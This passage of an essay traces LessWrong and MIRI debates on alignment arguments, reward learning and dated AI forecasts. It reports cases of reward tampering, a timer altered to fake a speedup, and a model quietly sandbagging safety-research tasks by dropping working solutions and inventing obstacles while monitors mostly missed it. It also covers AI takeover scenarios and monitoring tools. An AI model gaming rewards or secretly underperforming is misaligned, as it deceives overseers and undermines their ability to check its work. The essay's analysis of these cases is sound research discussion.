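Other members thought even Christiano had accepted too much. Alex Turner, whose PhD was on the theory of reinforcement learning, disputed the idea that an AI trained with rewards will want rewards. Suppose someone presses a button to reward a robot whenever it puts trash in a can. People had worried that a smart enough robot would seize the button. In *Reward is not the optimization target* (2022), Turner pointed out that pressing the button strengthens whatever computations led to the action, such as recognizing trash and picking it up. The robot wasn't thinking about the button, so it doesn't learn to want it. If the robot later finds out what the button does, it has a reason not to press it, because rewarding itself for pressing buttons would make it stop collecting trash.

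Gwern disagreed, arguing that reward is the target for a broad range of training algorithms, as *When is reward ever the optimization target* recounts. Turner later limited his claim to certain common algorithms. He also admitted, in *2025-era reward hacking does not show that reward is the optimization target*, that he had overlooked that language models learn about reward from text before reward-based training begins, so the training could strengthen thoughts about it. But he still saw little sign of that. In one experiment, Anthropic tried to nudge Claude by stages into altering its own reward function, and Claude did so in only 8 of 33,000 trials. A reader brought up a case where an AI had to make a program run faster and instead changed the timer to report zero. Turner puts most such cheating in a separate category, in which a model finds an unintended way to do the task without aiming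 for the reward itself, though changing the timer is close to the line between the two.

If Turner is right, one kind of disaster is less likely, but giving an AI the intended goals is still not easy. If reward only strengthens whatever computations the AI was running at the time, developers can't assume that it will end up pursuing what they rewarded. Yudkowsky had made much the same point using natural selection as an example.

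Quintin Pope, another alignment researcher, thought that comparison with evolution was worthless. Pope's *My Objections to “We're All Gonna Die with Eliezer Yudkowsky”* (2023) replied to a podcast interview in which Yudkowsky had said AI was almost certain to end humanity. Pope put the chance of doom at about 5%. He argued that evolution could change how people learn and what they find rewarding, but couldn't adjust their values directly. Our ancestors also had no concept of genetic fitness, so they could hardly have learned to value it. AI developers, by contrast, adjust the network that does the thinking, and a language model already has a concept of what people want.

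Yudkowsky had used ice cream as an example of a goal that went astray, since people evolved to like fruit and meat and then invented something they liked more. Pope replied that people learn to like ice cream because eating it triggers a reward in the brain. He concluded that developers should avoid rewarding an AI for bad actions. He granted that this isn't easy, and it is hardest in the cases that worry Yudkowsky, where the person giving the reward can't tell that an action is bad.

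Pope also objected to Yudkowsky's picture of human minds as one tiny corner in a vast space of possible minds, because real data seldom fill the space available to them. For example, researchers had trained an image classifier with nearly 30 million parameters by adjusting only 40 numbers. Companies also train their models mostly on human writing, so the minds they build should be more like ours than a random draw from that space would be. This is a good reason not to expect a random mind, but it doesn't show what a model will want, since two people can read the same books and want very different things.

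A related argument for doom, the counting argument, is that a trained AI is more likely to be pretending to be aligned than to be aligned, because a pretender could have any of a huge number of secret goals, while an aligned AI can have only a few acceptable ones. *Counting arguments provide no evidence for AI doom* (Belrose and Pope, 2024) answered that the same reasoning would prove that neural networks can't learn anything general.

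Suppose a network has to answer yes or no for objects with ten yes-or-no properties. There are 2¹⁰ = 1,024 possible objects. If the network sees the correct answers for 900 of them, 2¹²⁴ rules, or about 2 × 10³⁷, fit those answers. Only one of these rules is right about all 124 remaining objects, and exactly half are wrong about any given one of those objects. Someone who counted rules would expect the network to do no better than a coin toss on new objects, but real networks often do far better. Training heavily favors some rules over others, so you can predict almost nothing about how a network will answer from the number of rules that fit.

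One reply was that networks generalize well partly because researchers spent years finding methods that prevent bad generalization, and nobody yet has such methods for secret goals. Lauro Langosco and colleagues also showed that an AI can easily learn the wrong rule. They trained one on a video game in which a coin always lay at the far right of the level. When they moved the coin, the AI often ran past it to the right-hand end. Varying the coin's position in a small share of the training levels largely fixed this, but the researchers had to know what to vary. Belrose and Pope are right that counting possible goals doesn't establish how likely secret goals are, but their argument doesn't show that such goals are unlikely.

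### Did language models refute the old argument?

Matthew Barnett, then a researcher at Epoch AI, argued in *Evaluating the historical value misspecification argument* (2023) that MIRI had overlooked good news. He said its researchers used to describe two hard tasks: specifying a function that rates outcomes roughly as people would, and getting an AI to pursue what the function rates highly. Barnett claimed that GPT-4, which OpenAI released that year, had made the first task much easier, because anyone could ask it whether an outcome was good and usually get a sensible answer. He thought programmers could soon use such a model as the function.

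GPT-4 also tended to do what people meant. In a 2017 talk, Soares had described the scene in *Fantasia* where Mickey Mouse orders a broom to fill a cauldron and the broom floods the room. He called this a "pretty realistic" picture of AI. Barnett did not expect near-future models to fail like that. He added that he was not claiming GPT-4 cared about people, or that MIRI had expected a superintelligence not to understand them.

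Yudkowsky replied as if Barnett had made that second claim. He wrote that he had never, since 1996, thought it would be hard for a superintelligence to predict what people would approve of. He thought the hard part was getting an AI to *want* it, and that the complexity of human values mattered because all of it had to go into the AI's goals. In May 2024 he added a note repeating this to the top of *The Hidden Complexity of Wishes*. Several readers found this frustrating, since it left Barnett's actual argument unanswered.

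Other commenters identified the disagreement more clearly. If a full description of human values takes n bits, a goal picked blindly has about a 1 in 2ⁿ chance of matching it, which is less than 1 in 10³⁰⁰ even if n is only 1,000. But an AI that already contains a good model of human values needs only a short instruction that points to the model, such as "do what this model calls good". A defender of MIRI objected that "dial a random phone number and ask the person who answers what's good" is also a short instruction, and nobody thinks it solves alignment. Others answered that a stranger on the phone lacks the context and can't keep up with the AI, whereas a language model can be part of the system that makes every decision. Stephen McAleese, commenting on *Evaluating the historical value misspecification argument*, pointed out that developers already do something similar, because they build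 the scoring model used in training from a language model, and it inherits the language model's knowledge.

The discussion then returned to the difference between beliefs and goals. Someone defending MIRI wrote that reality "bites back" when an AI has false beliefs, but not when it has the wrong preferences. A critic answered that developers choose what training penalizes, so if half the training examples reward good conduct, training penalizes bad conduct as much as a factual error. The defender replied with the best point on MIRI's side. Suppose developers want an AI that makes diamonds, but they get one that wants to calculate digits of pi and has worked out that making diamonds will keep its developers happy. It makes the same choices in training as an AI that really wants diamonds, so rewarding those choices can't separate the two. This argument is logically correct, but it doesn't show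 how often training would produce the AI that wants pi.

MIRI's old documents support both men in part. Soares wrote in 2016 that safely extracting preferences from a model of a human "would be no easy task", so MIRI did consider something difficult that now looks much easier. But MIRI also warned in its 2017 research agenda that an AI could be smart enough to figure out the intended goals without pursuing them. Rob Bensinger, who worked at MIRI, conceded that neither he nor Yudkowsky had expected AI to handle language so well so early. He said this changed some of their models of AI, though they did not think it made alignment much more likely to succeed.

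A year later, Barnett stood by his argument but regretted his careless wording. He restated it more simply, saying that people on LessWrong around 2015 had often imagined an AI that followed a flawed instruction literally, with disastrous results, and that language models usually don't behave that way. That claim is hard to dispute, but people still disagree about whether models that follow the spirit of an instruction today will still do so when they can get away with something else.

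### MIRI goes public

By then MIRI had largely stopped expecting research to solve the alignment problem in time. In March 2023 Yudkowsky called in *Time* magazine for an indefinite worldwide halt to large AI training runs. In January 2024 MIRI, which had avoided publicity for much of its history, announced that it would put policy and public communication ahead of alignment research. It now wanted governments to stop anyone from building superintelligence, though it had once planned to build a friendly one itself.

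In September 2025 Yudkowsky and Soares published *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* for the general public. The book argues that a superintelligence built with anything like present methods would kill everyone. Companies grow AIs by training instead of designing them, they argue, so nobody chooses what the AIs end up wanting, and a superintelligence that wanted alien things would kill people as a side effect of pursuing its goals. In *Intelligence Isn't Ineffable*, a page of the book's online supplement, they write that AI today is more like alchemy than chemistry, but that someone who calls intelligence unknowable is betting that even a million more years of science won't explain it.

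Critics who had followed the earlier debate recognized many of the arguments. *Unfalsifiable stories of doom*, a reply posted on the EA Forum, criticizes Yudkowsky and Soares for relying on an extended metaphor about evolution, not stating their premises clearly, and offering no theory that data could refute. Pope had already attacked the evolution comparison. The online supplement also relies on the idea that there are many ways to perform well in training, which is close to the counting argument that Belrose and Pope rejected.

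The complaint about testing is only partly fair. A theory about what happens after AI overpowers humanity can't be tested safely, whether or not it is correct. But the steps leading up to a takeover can be tested. If good behavior reliably carried over from training to very different situations, and kept doing so as models got more capable, Yudkowsky and Soares would have a much weaker case.

### What the 2026 findings say about it

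In *Teaching Claude Why* (May 2026), Kutasov and colleagues at Anthropic trained older Claude models to advise people facing ethical dilemmas. The models then behaved much better in a test where they faced fictional dilemmas themselves, although giving advice is quite different from facing temptation. Training on documents that explain how Claude should act and why, and on stories about AIs that behave well, also helped.

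This fits Pope's view that models can learn human values from human examples. The same researchers also trained models directly on cases like those in the test. Those models did better on the test but no better in separate audits, so they had apparently learned to handle the test cases without learning to behave better in general. Yudkowsky had warned about this kind of failure. The difference between the two results suggests that the choice of training material matters a great deal, as Christiano would expect, and that a good score on a test resembling the training material is weak evidence of good values.

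Jack Lindsey, of Anthropic's interpretability team, was less encouraging in December 2026. Explaining the team's new priorities, Lindsey wrote that alignment training "often generalizes poorly" and that attempts to shape Claude's character often changed its behavior only in narrow contexts. Both accounts can be right, because Lindsey was summing up experience across many efforts, while Kutasov and colleagues reported particular methods that worked. Together they suggest that good behavior sometimes carries over, but that developers can't count on it.

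Lindsey's update also bears on whether anyone can read an AI's thoughts. The team has moved away from trying to explain completely how a model works, which proved very difficult. It has had more success turning a model's internal activity into text, and Anthropic uses monitors based on such tools. Yudkowsky's 2022 dismissal of the whole approach now looks too strong, but his objection hasn't been answered, because the tools still aren't reliable enough to be the main defense.

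In November 2026, OpenAI reported that its model GPT-6 Astra did worse on some coding tasks when it took them to be safety research than on matched tasks presented as work on AI capabilities, without disclosing this. Staff had seen it drop working solutions and invent obstacles, and OpenAI's monitors mostly missed the problem. This was the most awkward finding for Christiano, whose hope that AI will speed up alignment research depends on models doing that research honestly and on people being able to check it.

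The case also matters for the argument between Barnett and Yudkowsky, because the model gave no sign of misunderstanding its instructions, yet did worse work than it could. An earlier OpenAI model had shown essentially no such gap between ability and performance, which fits Yudkowsky's warning that problems can first appear in more capable systems. But OpenAI's report describes nothing like a plan to take over. The poor work was associated with ethical doubts about the tasks, some of which involved teaching models to evade monitors, and OpenAI said that openly refusing many of the tasks would arguably have been right. A model that quietly spoils work it thinks is wrong may have learned something about human morality but not that it should be honest with the people in charge.

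OpenAI caught the behavior in a system that had not killed anyone, measured it, and published the results. Christiano said people would learn from early failures of this kind. How much they will learn from this one is uncertain, because OpenAI found that the gap had grown during reinforcement learning but could not find the exact cause.

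## Dated forecasts and how they came out

Members of the community have made predictions with dates, and many of those dates have passed, although the argument about alignment remains unsettled. Scoring a prediction fairly requires its exact wording, deadline and probability, but the best-known forecasts usually lack a probability.

### Yudkowsky's early dates

Two of Yudkowsky's early forecasts were wrong. In 1999, when he was about 20, he guessed that nanotechnology powerful enough to destroy the planet would arrive "no later than 2010". In 2001 he expected his own small team to build an AI that would surpass people "sometime between 2005 and 2020, probably around 2008 or 2010".

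AI governance researcher Ben Garfinkel collected both forecasts in *On Deference and Yudkowsky's AI Risk Estimates* (2022). Yudkowsky had recently announced that humanity was almost sure to die, and Garfinkel worried that newcomers were taking his word for it. He argued that Yudkowsky's estimate deserved no more weight than that of any other smart person who had spent years on the subject. Besides the two failed dates, he criticized as overconfident Yudkowsky's 2008 expectation that a few programmers in a basement, with little computing power, would set off an intelligence explosion. Garfinkel acknowledged that he had cherry-picked the examples and that a balanced survey would make Yudkowsky look better. He estimated the risk this century in the low-to-mid single digits.

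Richard Ngo objected that people who break new ground nearly always have mixed records, while many people with clean records never made a big claim. He agreed that Yudkowsky was overconfident, but preferred to discount his confidence and still take his general picture seriously. He thought that if Yudkowsky's probabilities were twice as high as they should be, that would rarely change which projects a funder should support.

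Rohin Shah replied that the gap was far larger than a factor of two. If AI has a 99.99% chance of killing everyone, preventing an engineered pandemic matters to humanity's survival in only 1 case out of 10,000. If the chance is 50%, it matters in half of all cases, which makes the same work 5,000 times as valuable. Shah's argument is stronger for anyone dividing money between AI and other dangers, but Ngo's advice suits a researcher deciding which ideas to study.

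Reflecting later on *On Deference and Yudkowsky's AI Risk Estimates*, Garfinkel wrote that he would either drop his general claim about deference or defend it more explicitly. He still thought it relevant that Yudkowsky had once made an equally extreme forecast about a different technology. It is relevant, but two misses from before Yudkowsky turned 23 are a small sample, and they were chosen because they were bad forecasts.

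### A date from the brain

In 2020 Ajeya Cotra, then at Open Philanthropy, tried a more systematic way to forecast when somebody could afford to train transformative AI, meaning AI that changes the world as much as the Industrial Revolution did. She started with a rough figure for the brain's computation, about 10¹⁵ operations a second, then estimated how much computation it would take to train a machine that could do as much.

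Cotra compared several possible answers. By age 32, a person has been learning for about 10⁹ seconds, which at about 10¹⁵ operations per second comes to about 10²⁴ operations. At the other extreme, she estimated that all the nervous systems in evolutionary history had performed about 10⁴¹ operations. Other estimates, based on how much data neural networks needed at the time, fell in between. She weighted these possibilities and projected how fast chips would get cheaper, algorithms would improve and budgets would grow. Her median was about 2050, which she moved to about 2040 two years later.

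Yudkowsky objected in 2021 that a brain and a computer program use computation so differently that a figure for one is almost useless for estimating the other. He argued that people can't know how much computation the machine needs until they know how to build it. The enormous range between Cotra's lowest and highest estimates supports his argument, although she had included that range because nobody knew how much was needed.

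Her method went wrong mostly in its assumption about algorithms, according to a later assessment on LessWrong's page for *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*. The pseudonymous writer Nostalgebraist had complained that the model, despite its complexity, depended on one or two guesses, but he had focused on the price of chips and mentioned algorithms only as a second example.

The size of the error can be estimated from Daniel Kokotajlo's *What 2026 looks like* (2021), a scenario that used Cotra's figures but sped them up by about half. In it, better algorithms cut the computation needed for a given model tenfold between 2020 and 2025. Without that speed-up, Cotra's rate works out at about 1.36 times a year, or 4.6 times over five years. Epoch AI's more recent estimate of sixfold a year compounds to 7,776 times over five years. The two estimates may not measure exactly the same thing, but no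 plausible adjustment would close the gap.

Nobody can score Cotra's dates yet, because 2040 and 2050 are still in the future. She no longer seems to hold them, given her 2026 extrapolation to superintelligence within a year.

### The Olympiad bet

Christiano and Yudkowsky both gave probabilities that an AI would win a gold medal at the International Mathematical Olympiad, a contest for high school students. In November 2021, Yudkowsky gave a probability of "at least 16%" that this would happen by the end of 2025. Christiano settled on 8% after looking at old problems and medal cutoffs. In *IMO challenge bet with Eliezer* (2022), Christiano wrote that someone had to build the AI before that year's contest and that it had to work under the contest's time limits.

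He separately gave a 4% chance that an AI would solve the hardest problem at any Olympiad from 2022 to 2025. He defined the hardest problem in advance as problem 6, with two exceptions. He would use problem 3 instead if problem 6 was geometry, or if problem 6 was algebra and problem 3 was combinatorics (the mathematics of counting and arrangement).

In July 2025 an experimental OpenAI model reached the gold-medal standard at the International Math Olympiad (IMO). Willison, in *OpenAI's gold medal performance on the International Math Olympiad*, quotes the researcher Alexander Wei on the conditions: two sessions of four and a half hours, no tools or internet, and proofs written in ordinary language. Google DeepMind's Gemini Deep Think scored 35 out of 42, according to AI Forecast Ledger's *Every AI forecast, graded against reality* (2026). The deadline was open to some argument because the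 two men had sometimes written "by the end of 2025" and sometimes "before the 2025 IMO". In the discussion of the market *Will an AI get gold on any International Math Olympiad*, Christiano asked for the second, stricter reading. The market resolved yes, and he agreed.

Christiano lost on the medal but was right to doubt that an AI would solve the hardest problem. Both systems solved five problems in 2025 and failed the sixth, a combinatorics problem that was the hardest by Christiano's rule. A Google DeepMind system had solved problem 6 in 2024, but the rule picked problem 3 that year because it was combinatorics and problem 6 was algebra. The system did not solve problem 3. Yudkowsky gave no probability for the hardest problem.

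The usual way to score a probability is the Brier score:

(forecast − outcome)².

The outcome is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it didn't, and a lower score is better. Christiano's score for the medal is (0.08 − 1)² = 0.846, and Yudkowsky's is (0.16 − 1)² = 0.706. The table also includes a LessWrong commenter's forecast, the price one trader left on the prediction market after betting it down from 58%, and a coin toss.

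| Forecast of a gold medal | Probability | Score if yes | Score if no |
|---|---|---|---|
| Christiano | 8% | 0.846 | 0.006 |
| Yudkowsky | 16% | 0.706 | 0.026 |
| LessWrong commenter | 30% | 0.490 | 0.090 |
| Market in early 2022 | 40% | 0.360 | 0.160 |
| Coin toss | 50% | 0.250 | 0.250 |

Yudkowsky's forecast scored better than Christiano's but worse than a 50% forecast would have. One result can't show whether a 50% forecast reflects good judgment or a lazy guess. Yudkowsky had given the medal twice the probability that Christiano had, so a judge who had trusted them equally should now favor Yudkowsky by 2 to 1. Christiano called this one bit of credit. If no AI had won, Christiano would have gained only about an eighth of a bit. Even if Yudkowsky's probabilities were exactly right every time, it would take around 90 questions like this one, on average, to reach odds of 20 to 1 in his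 favor.

The bet was also a weaker test than it seemed. One reply under the post described it as a contest between a few hours of Christiano's thinking and a few hours of Yudkowsky's, and Christiano admitted that he had never worked in the field. Progress in a small field like automated theorem proving was little evidence of what would happen where companies were investing heavily. Still, Christiano said in advance that if an AI won gold, he expected to raise his probability of transformative AI by 2040 from 25% to about 40%, and his probability of a hard takeoff from 30% to about 50%.

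The young Yudkowsky expected nanotechnology and superintelligence far too soon, but he later gave a low probability to AI winning the medal by the forecast date, which it did. Whatever bias Garfinkel found in the young Yudkowsky, a habit of expecting everything early doesn't explain both errors.

### "What 2026 looks like," five years on

Kokotajlo published his scenario in August 2021, more than a year before ChatGPT was released. He wrote a plausible history of 2022, assumed it had happened, wrote 2023 as its continuation, and went on year by year through 2026. He attached no probabilities and expected reality to diverge from the scenario quickly. He asked anyone who held that divergence against him to show an equally detailed scenario they had written in 2021.

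He reviewed the essay with the editor Clara Collier this year. The verdicts below draw on Collier (2026), *Before he wrote AI 2027, he predicted the world in 2026*, and on what has happened since.

| Year | Forecast | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| 2022 | Companies turn models into chatbots that are fun but shallow | Right |
| 2023 | Models cost hundreds of millions of dollars and earn it back in about a year | Roughly right |
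| 2024 | The largest training run takes about 5 × 10²⁵ operations | Right, by Epoch AI's estimate that June |
| 2024 | Excitement fades and chatbot growth slows | Wrong |
| 2024 | New factories ease the chip shortage | Wrong |
| 2024 | The US and China fight over chips | Right, but export controls came in 2022 |
| 2025 | AI matches experts at Diplomacy, a game of negotiation | Mostly right, but in 2022 |
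| 2025 | Developers make models run longer instead of making them bigger | Right |
| 2025 | Researchers set traps for AIs and get confusing results | Right |
| 2025 | AI turns out to have written a popular LessWrong post | Neither Collier nor Kokotajlo knew of one |
| 2026 | AI assistants do useful paid work | Right |
| 2026 | Training on games produces those assistants | Wrong |
| 2026 | Hundreds of millions of people talk to chatbots | Right, but too low |
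| 2026 | AI does not speed up world economic growth | Right so far |
| 2026 | AI propaganda splits the internet into political territories | Wrong |

The forecast about longer running times is probably the most impressive. Kokotajlo imagined that a model would write notes to itself as it worked, and that developers would then combine several models into a "bureaucracy" whose members called on each other and checked each other's work. Researchers now call the notes chain of thought, and programmers build the bureaucracies as teams of agents. He told Collier that he had kept asking what the obvious next step was, and that he was lucky to get the exact years.

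He expected developers to get there by training language models on games such as Diplomacy, but they mostly used mathematics, programming and web research. The Diplomacy result was also weaker than it sounds, because Cicero, the program that achieved it in 2022, played as well as people who didn't know they were facing an AI. Kokotajlo recalled that its makers kept this secret partly because players who knew might have talked it into giving up its pieces.

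*Evaluating “What 2026 Looks Like” So Far* (2025), by an outside scorer, reached a similar verdict. It split the sections on 2022 through 2024 into 35 claims and rated 19 right, 9 partly right and 7 wrong. The share rated fully right fell from 7 of 9 for 2022 to 7 of 16 for 2024, as expected when each year builds on the last. The scorer spent about an hour on it, relied mostly on intuition and changed several scores after hearing from Eli Lifland, who was about to publish a scenario with Kokotajlo. Another scorer could easily rate a few claims differently, but probably not enough to make the forecasts look bad.

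Kokotajlo did worse on society than on technology. His essay referred in passing to "Harris' election", but Kamala Harris lost in 2024. He expected companies and parties to use AI to push people's opinions, and conservatives to build separate online services in response. He told Collier that he was "probably just wrong" about this, though he also thought the propaganda might be as strong as he had predicted without anyone noticing. This forecast should still count as a miss, because the same defense could be made for almost any forecast of hidden influence.

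His record on how chatbots would describe themselves is harder to score because he has made opposing forecasts. He predicted that companies would first make chatbots deny having feelings, and that users would find this dull, so the bots would learn to tell a consistent story about their desires and grievances. In October 2023 he reversed the forecast, reasoning that the few companies with the best models could resist what users wanted. After Anthropic published its constitution for Claude, he wondered whether he had been right the first time.

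The published essay also left out Kokotajlo's unfinished draft for 2027, in which AI took over the world, so its good record so far covers only the easier part of his forecast. His median for AGI was then about 2029. He stopped at 2026 because he found the takeover hard to write. In a later comment on *What 2026 looks like*, he said that many readers who expected AGI decades away had nodded along without noticing where the story was heading.

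### AI 2027

Kokotajlo, now running a nonprofit called the AI Futures Project, published another forecast, *AI 2027*, with Alexander and three others on April 3, 2025. *AI 2027* describes a fictional company, OpenBrain, whose AI takes over its programming work early in 2027 and helps build superintelligence by the end of that year. It has two endings, one in which the race continues and another in which people slow down.

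The title *AI 2027* misled people about how confident its authors were. They explained that 2027 was their modal year, the single most likely one, and that their medians were later. A forecaster who gives 2027 a 20% chance and every other year less can still think the event will probably happen after 2027. In Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing AI 2027*, Alexander wrote that Kokotajlo's median had already slipped to 2028 and suggested reading the scenario as roughly an 80th-percentile case for speed. Lifland, another author, said in AXRP's *50* (2026) that vague stories are more likely to be true, but detailed ones give people something specific to examine.

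Even collaborators thought the dates were too early. FutureSearch (2025), a forecasting company that helped write the timeline forecast, expected it to take about three times as long for AIs to outperform the best programmers. Habryka, whose team at Lightcone Infrastructure built the website, also thought the timelines were too short, though he expected reality to end up closer to this story than to any other he had seen.

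The most detailed attack came in June 2025 from titotal, a pseudonymous physicist who posted a long critique of the timeline model on LessWrong. The model starts from time horizons, which METR measures by how long a task takes a skilled person. If an AI can reliably do tasks that take people an hour, its horizon is one hour. Horizons had been doubling every few months, and in one version of the model each doubling takes 10% less time than the last. If the first takes T months, infinitely many doublings take

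T + 0.9T + 0.81T + … = T ÷ (1 − 0.9) = 10T.

With T at 4.5 months, the horizon becomes infinite after 45 months whether the AI starts with one-hour or one-second tasks. The answer therefore depends largely on the curve's assumed shape and hardly at all on current ability. titotal thought there was little evidence for that shape and found that a graph the authors had shared did not match their model's output.

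The forecasters expected the curve to steepen because an AI that can manage a two-year project may need few new skills to manage a four-year one. This makes some acceleration plausible, but it doesn't justify the specific figure of 10%. They admitted the error in the graph, which affects how they score, because horizons later grew at 0.66 times the pace on the published curve but 1.04 times the pace on the corrected one. By August 2026, Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026) wrote in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* that forecasting from time horizons had "huge weaknesses", and they added two other methods. Lifland had never fully trusted the original model, which gave December 2028 for an AI that outperforms the best programmers. His own median was 2030, which he now thinks looks more accurate.

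The AI Futures Project published its first grades for *AI 2027* in February 2026. *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* calculated a pace for each numerical prediction, where 100% means events are on schedule and 50% means they are moving half as fast. It put the overall pace at about 65%. *AI 2027* had predicted a score of 85% by mid-2025 on SWE-bench Verified, a test of fixing real software problems, but the best model got 74.5%. OpenAI's annualized revenue reached about $20 billion, slightly ahead of the $18 billion predicted for the leading company. Its valuation reached $500 billion in October 2025, four months later than predicted.

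Their general descriptions were more accurate. They expected agents to impress in demonstrations, often fail in practice and spread first among programmers, which is roughly what happened. They overestimated the leading American company's lead, putting it at three to nine months when it was closer to two months at most.

In July Lifland and Kokotajlo raised the estimated pace to about 75% of the scenario's, and in August the team gave a range of 70–90%. Part of that increase may come from how they calculated the pace. The August evaluation left out older predictions, including the mid-2025 benchmark scores, which they had predicted badly. Even in February, averaging individual predictions rather than categories would have given 75% instead of 65%, because nearly half of the predictions were about computing power. AI progress has probably been somewhat slower than the scenario, but none of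 these percentages deserves too much weight on its own.

*Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* judged that, of the 2026 sections of *AI 2027*, "Coding Automation" had held up well but "China Wakes Up" had not. It found no sign that the Chinese government had merged the country's AI projects, as it does in the scenario. The update also judged security at Anthropic and OpenAI to be weaker than at the fictional OpenBrain. It listed public attention to AI as the biggest miss, but said the survey chosen to measure it may have been a poor one. In an exchange at Second Thoughts about an outside assessment, a reply on the grading said that revenue was further ahead of the forecast than before and that valuation was roughly back on trend.

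One of the more important predictions, due this month, was that AI would make research on better AI software go 1.9 times as fast by the end of 2026. METR estimated in October that Anthropic's progress had roughly doubled in speed, mostly because of AI. If that is right, the prediction was nearly on time, at least at Anthropic. But METR's range was wide enough that the prediction could also be badly wrong.

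The scenario's central events are still ahead, and their forecast dates keep changing. The dates moved later during 2025. In April 2026, AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) moved Kokotajlo's median for an "automated coder" from late 2029 to mid-2028, and Lifland's from early 2032 to mid-2030. An automated coder is an AI so useful that a company would rather lay off all its human programmers than give it up. The project shortened its timelines slightly again in August and clarified that the forecasts assume AI develops as fast as is technically possible, so the dates can't be scored in the ordinary way if governments or companies deliberately slow down.

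### Which forecasts people remember

People quote Kokotajlo's 2021 essay because it turned out well. If 50 people each wrote a scenario with a 5% chance of looking this good, the chance that at least one would succeed is 1 − 0.95⁵⁰, or about 92%. This selection effect is a weaker objection to Kokotajlo than to most forecasters, since hardly anyone was writing year-by-year scenarios of AI in 2021, and he had been asking people to write more. But it still has some force. One reader of his essay spent half an hour on a rival list, which few people cite. It correctly predicted that AI would pass the bar exam in 2023. It also predicted that the best models would get only about 40% on MATH, a set of competition problems, in 2024, but AI had already passed that score in 2022.

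Alexander's introduction to AI 2027 shows how this happens. He wrote of the earlier essay, "He got it all right". He then admitted that he didn't mean literally all and went through some exceptions, but the first sentence is much easier to remember.

Selection can also make forecasters look worse than they are. Garfinkel searched for Yudkowsky's mistakes and found some. AI Forecast Ledger, which grades what it calls the loudest public predictions about AI, had settled five by September 2026 and marked four as misses. The misses included claims that AI would write 90% of code by 2025 and that it would be smarter than any human by the end of 2025. The one hit was the Olympiad medal. A reader of that page might conclude that people exaggerate AI progress.

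Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, reached the opposite conclusion by comparing groups of forecasters over the previous 18 months. Superforecasters, people with excellent records on geopolitical questions, underestimated progress the most, along with the general public. AI experts came closer but still underestimated it, as did Todd himself. The heads of AI companies were slightly too optimistic, and what they expected in 6 months tended to take 6 to 18. Todd's results suggest that people who expected fast progress were more accurate in this period than those who were cautious, but they don't show that LessWrong members forecast better than everyone else, because most of the people he compared had no connection to the site.

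Members who want a fairer test have to choose the questions before they know the answers. Christiano and Yudkowsky tried to do this by looking for things that Yudkowsky thought very unlikely and Christiano didn't, so that Christiano could also risk a surprising prediction. They couldn't find a clean disagreement that would resolve, as Christiano put it, "before the end of days". Others made simpler bets. In *I bet $500 on AI winning the IMO gold medal by 2026*, a member took the same side as Yudkowsky against Michael Vassar, a former president of MIRI, and named Mowshowitz to settle any dispute. Vassar asked the member by email how winning such bets could change people's minds.

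## What members found by testing language models

Anyone with access to a language model can test it in an afternoon, while a forecast may take years to score. LessWrong members began testing models in 2019, when OpenAI released GPT-2 in stages, smallest version first. GPT-2 wrote convincing paragraphs in many styles, but Gwern recalled in *GPT 3* that it might drop a poem after a few lines and start a news story about Donald Trump. In a short post in 2019, a member called Gurkenglas suggested that if a later version could pass for a person in conversation, people could use it to imitate a team of safety researchers working on alignment.

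GPT-3 followed in May 2020 with 175 billion parameters, about 116 times as many as GPT-2. Two heavy users of GPT-2 reacted very differently to GPT-3.

### Gwern, Nostalgebraist and GPT-3

Nostalgebraist (2020) called OpenAI's GPT-3 paper disappointing within days of its release. He had not yet tried the model and was judging only the paper. GPT-2 had already shown that a much bigger network could do surprising things, and he thought GPT-3 only showed it again at a larger scale.

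Nostalgebraist was also puzzled by OpenAI's main claim about GPT-3. OpenAI reported that the model did better when its prompt, the text a user gives it to continue, included solved examples, often dozens of them. It called this meta-learning. But on one set of language tests, the first example helped and the rest added little. For simple arithmetic, OpenAI gave 50 solved sums, and Nostalgebraist asked what anyone who could already add would learn from the fiftieth. He was more impressed that GPT-3 could take an invented word, "farduddle", and use it sensibly in a sentence. OpenAI had tried only six such words, all successfully, and hardly discussed the result.

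Gwern spent June 2020 using GPT-3, mostly to write poems, parodies and dialogues. To measure progress, Gwern counted how many samples a person had to read to find one worth showing to others. The count was a few hundred for the smallest GPT-2, 50 to 100 for the largest, and about 5 for GPT-3 with a good prompt. Picking one sample in 100 takes log₂ 100 ≈ 6.6 bits of human selection, and picking one in 5 takes 2.3, so the person was contributing much less with GPT-3. However, Gwern was the only judge and had spent a week improving the prompts.

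Nostalgebraist was largely right about the examples. Reynolds and McDonell (2021), in *Prompt Programming for Large Language Models*, argued that examples mostly show GPT-3 which task to do. Ten translated sentences don't teach it French. OpenAI's ten-example translation prompt did worse than a prompt with no examples that labeled the French text and left a space for the English.

Gwern was right that OpenAI's scores understated what GPT-3 could do. In the discussion under his post, Nostalgebraist listed tests on which GPT-3 seemed unlikely to catch up with specially trained models. One was to judge whether a word has the same meaning in two sentences, and GPT-3 had scored below chance on it. Better prompts later raised its score above 70%, when the best systems scored 85%.

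Nostalgebraist also assumed that nobody would use prompts for practical work, because a few days spent preparing training data would give better results. He later admitted that OpenAI's decision to sell access to GPT-3 for use with prompts had blindsided him, and that calling the paper about the least interesting of its kind was "just wrong". Kokotajlo had made the best reply at the time, which was that OpenAI had predicted larger models would keep improving and had now tested the prediction. Another commenter, who had half expected some hidden limit, went from 60% to 90% confident that language models would keep scaling.

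In 2021 Nostalgebraist made a bolder forecast in an unfinished draft he published, *larger language models may disappoint you*. He expected future models to be very useful but not "smart" in any way that GPT-2 wasn't, and to stay weak at abstract reasoning. His example was a GPT-3 plot summary in which Dumbledore dies and then turns up alive in the hospital. He predicted that GPT-4 would still make this kind of mistake, though less often. He was probably right about that, but the Olympiad medals of 2025 show that he was wrong about abstract reasoning. Companies had trained models heavily in reasoning by then, so we can't tell from the medals what a larger GPT-3 could have done without that training.

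### Why one prompt proves little

The cognitive scientist Gary Marcus had published a list of GPT-2's blunders as evidence that it had no idea what it was talking about. A member's post, *is gpt 3 capable of reasoning*, reported that GPT-3 handled all the same examples well. Marcus and the computer scientist Ernest Davis then prepared new questions. *Experiments testing GPT-3's ability at commonsense reasoning* reports the results of 157 tests, which Douglas Summers-Stay ran because OpenAI had refused Marcus and Davis access.

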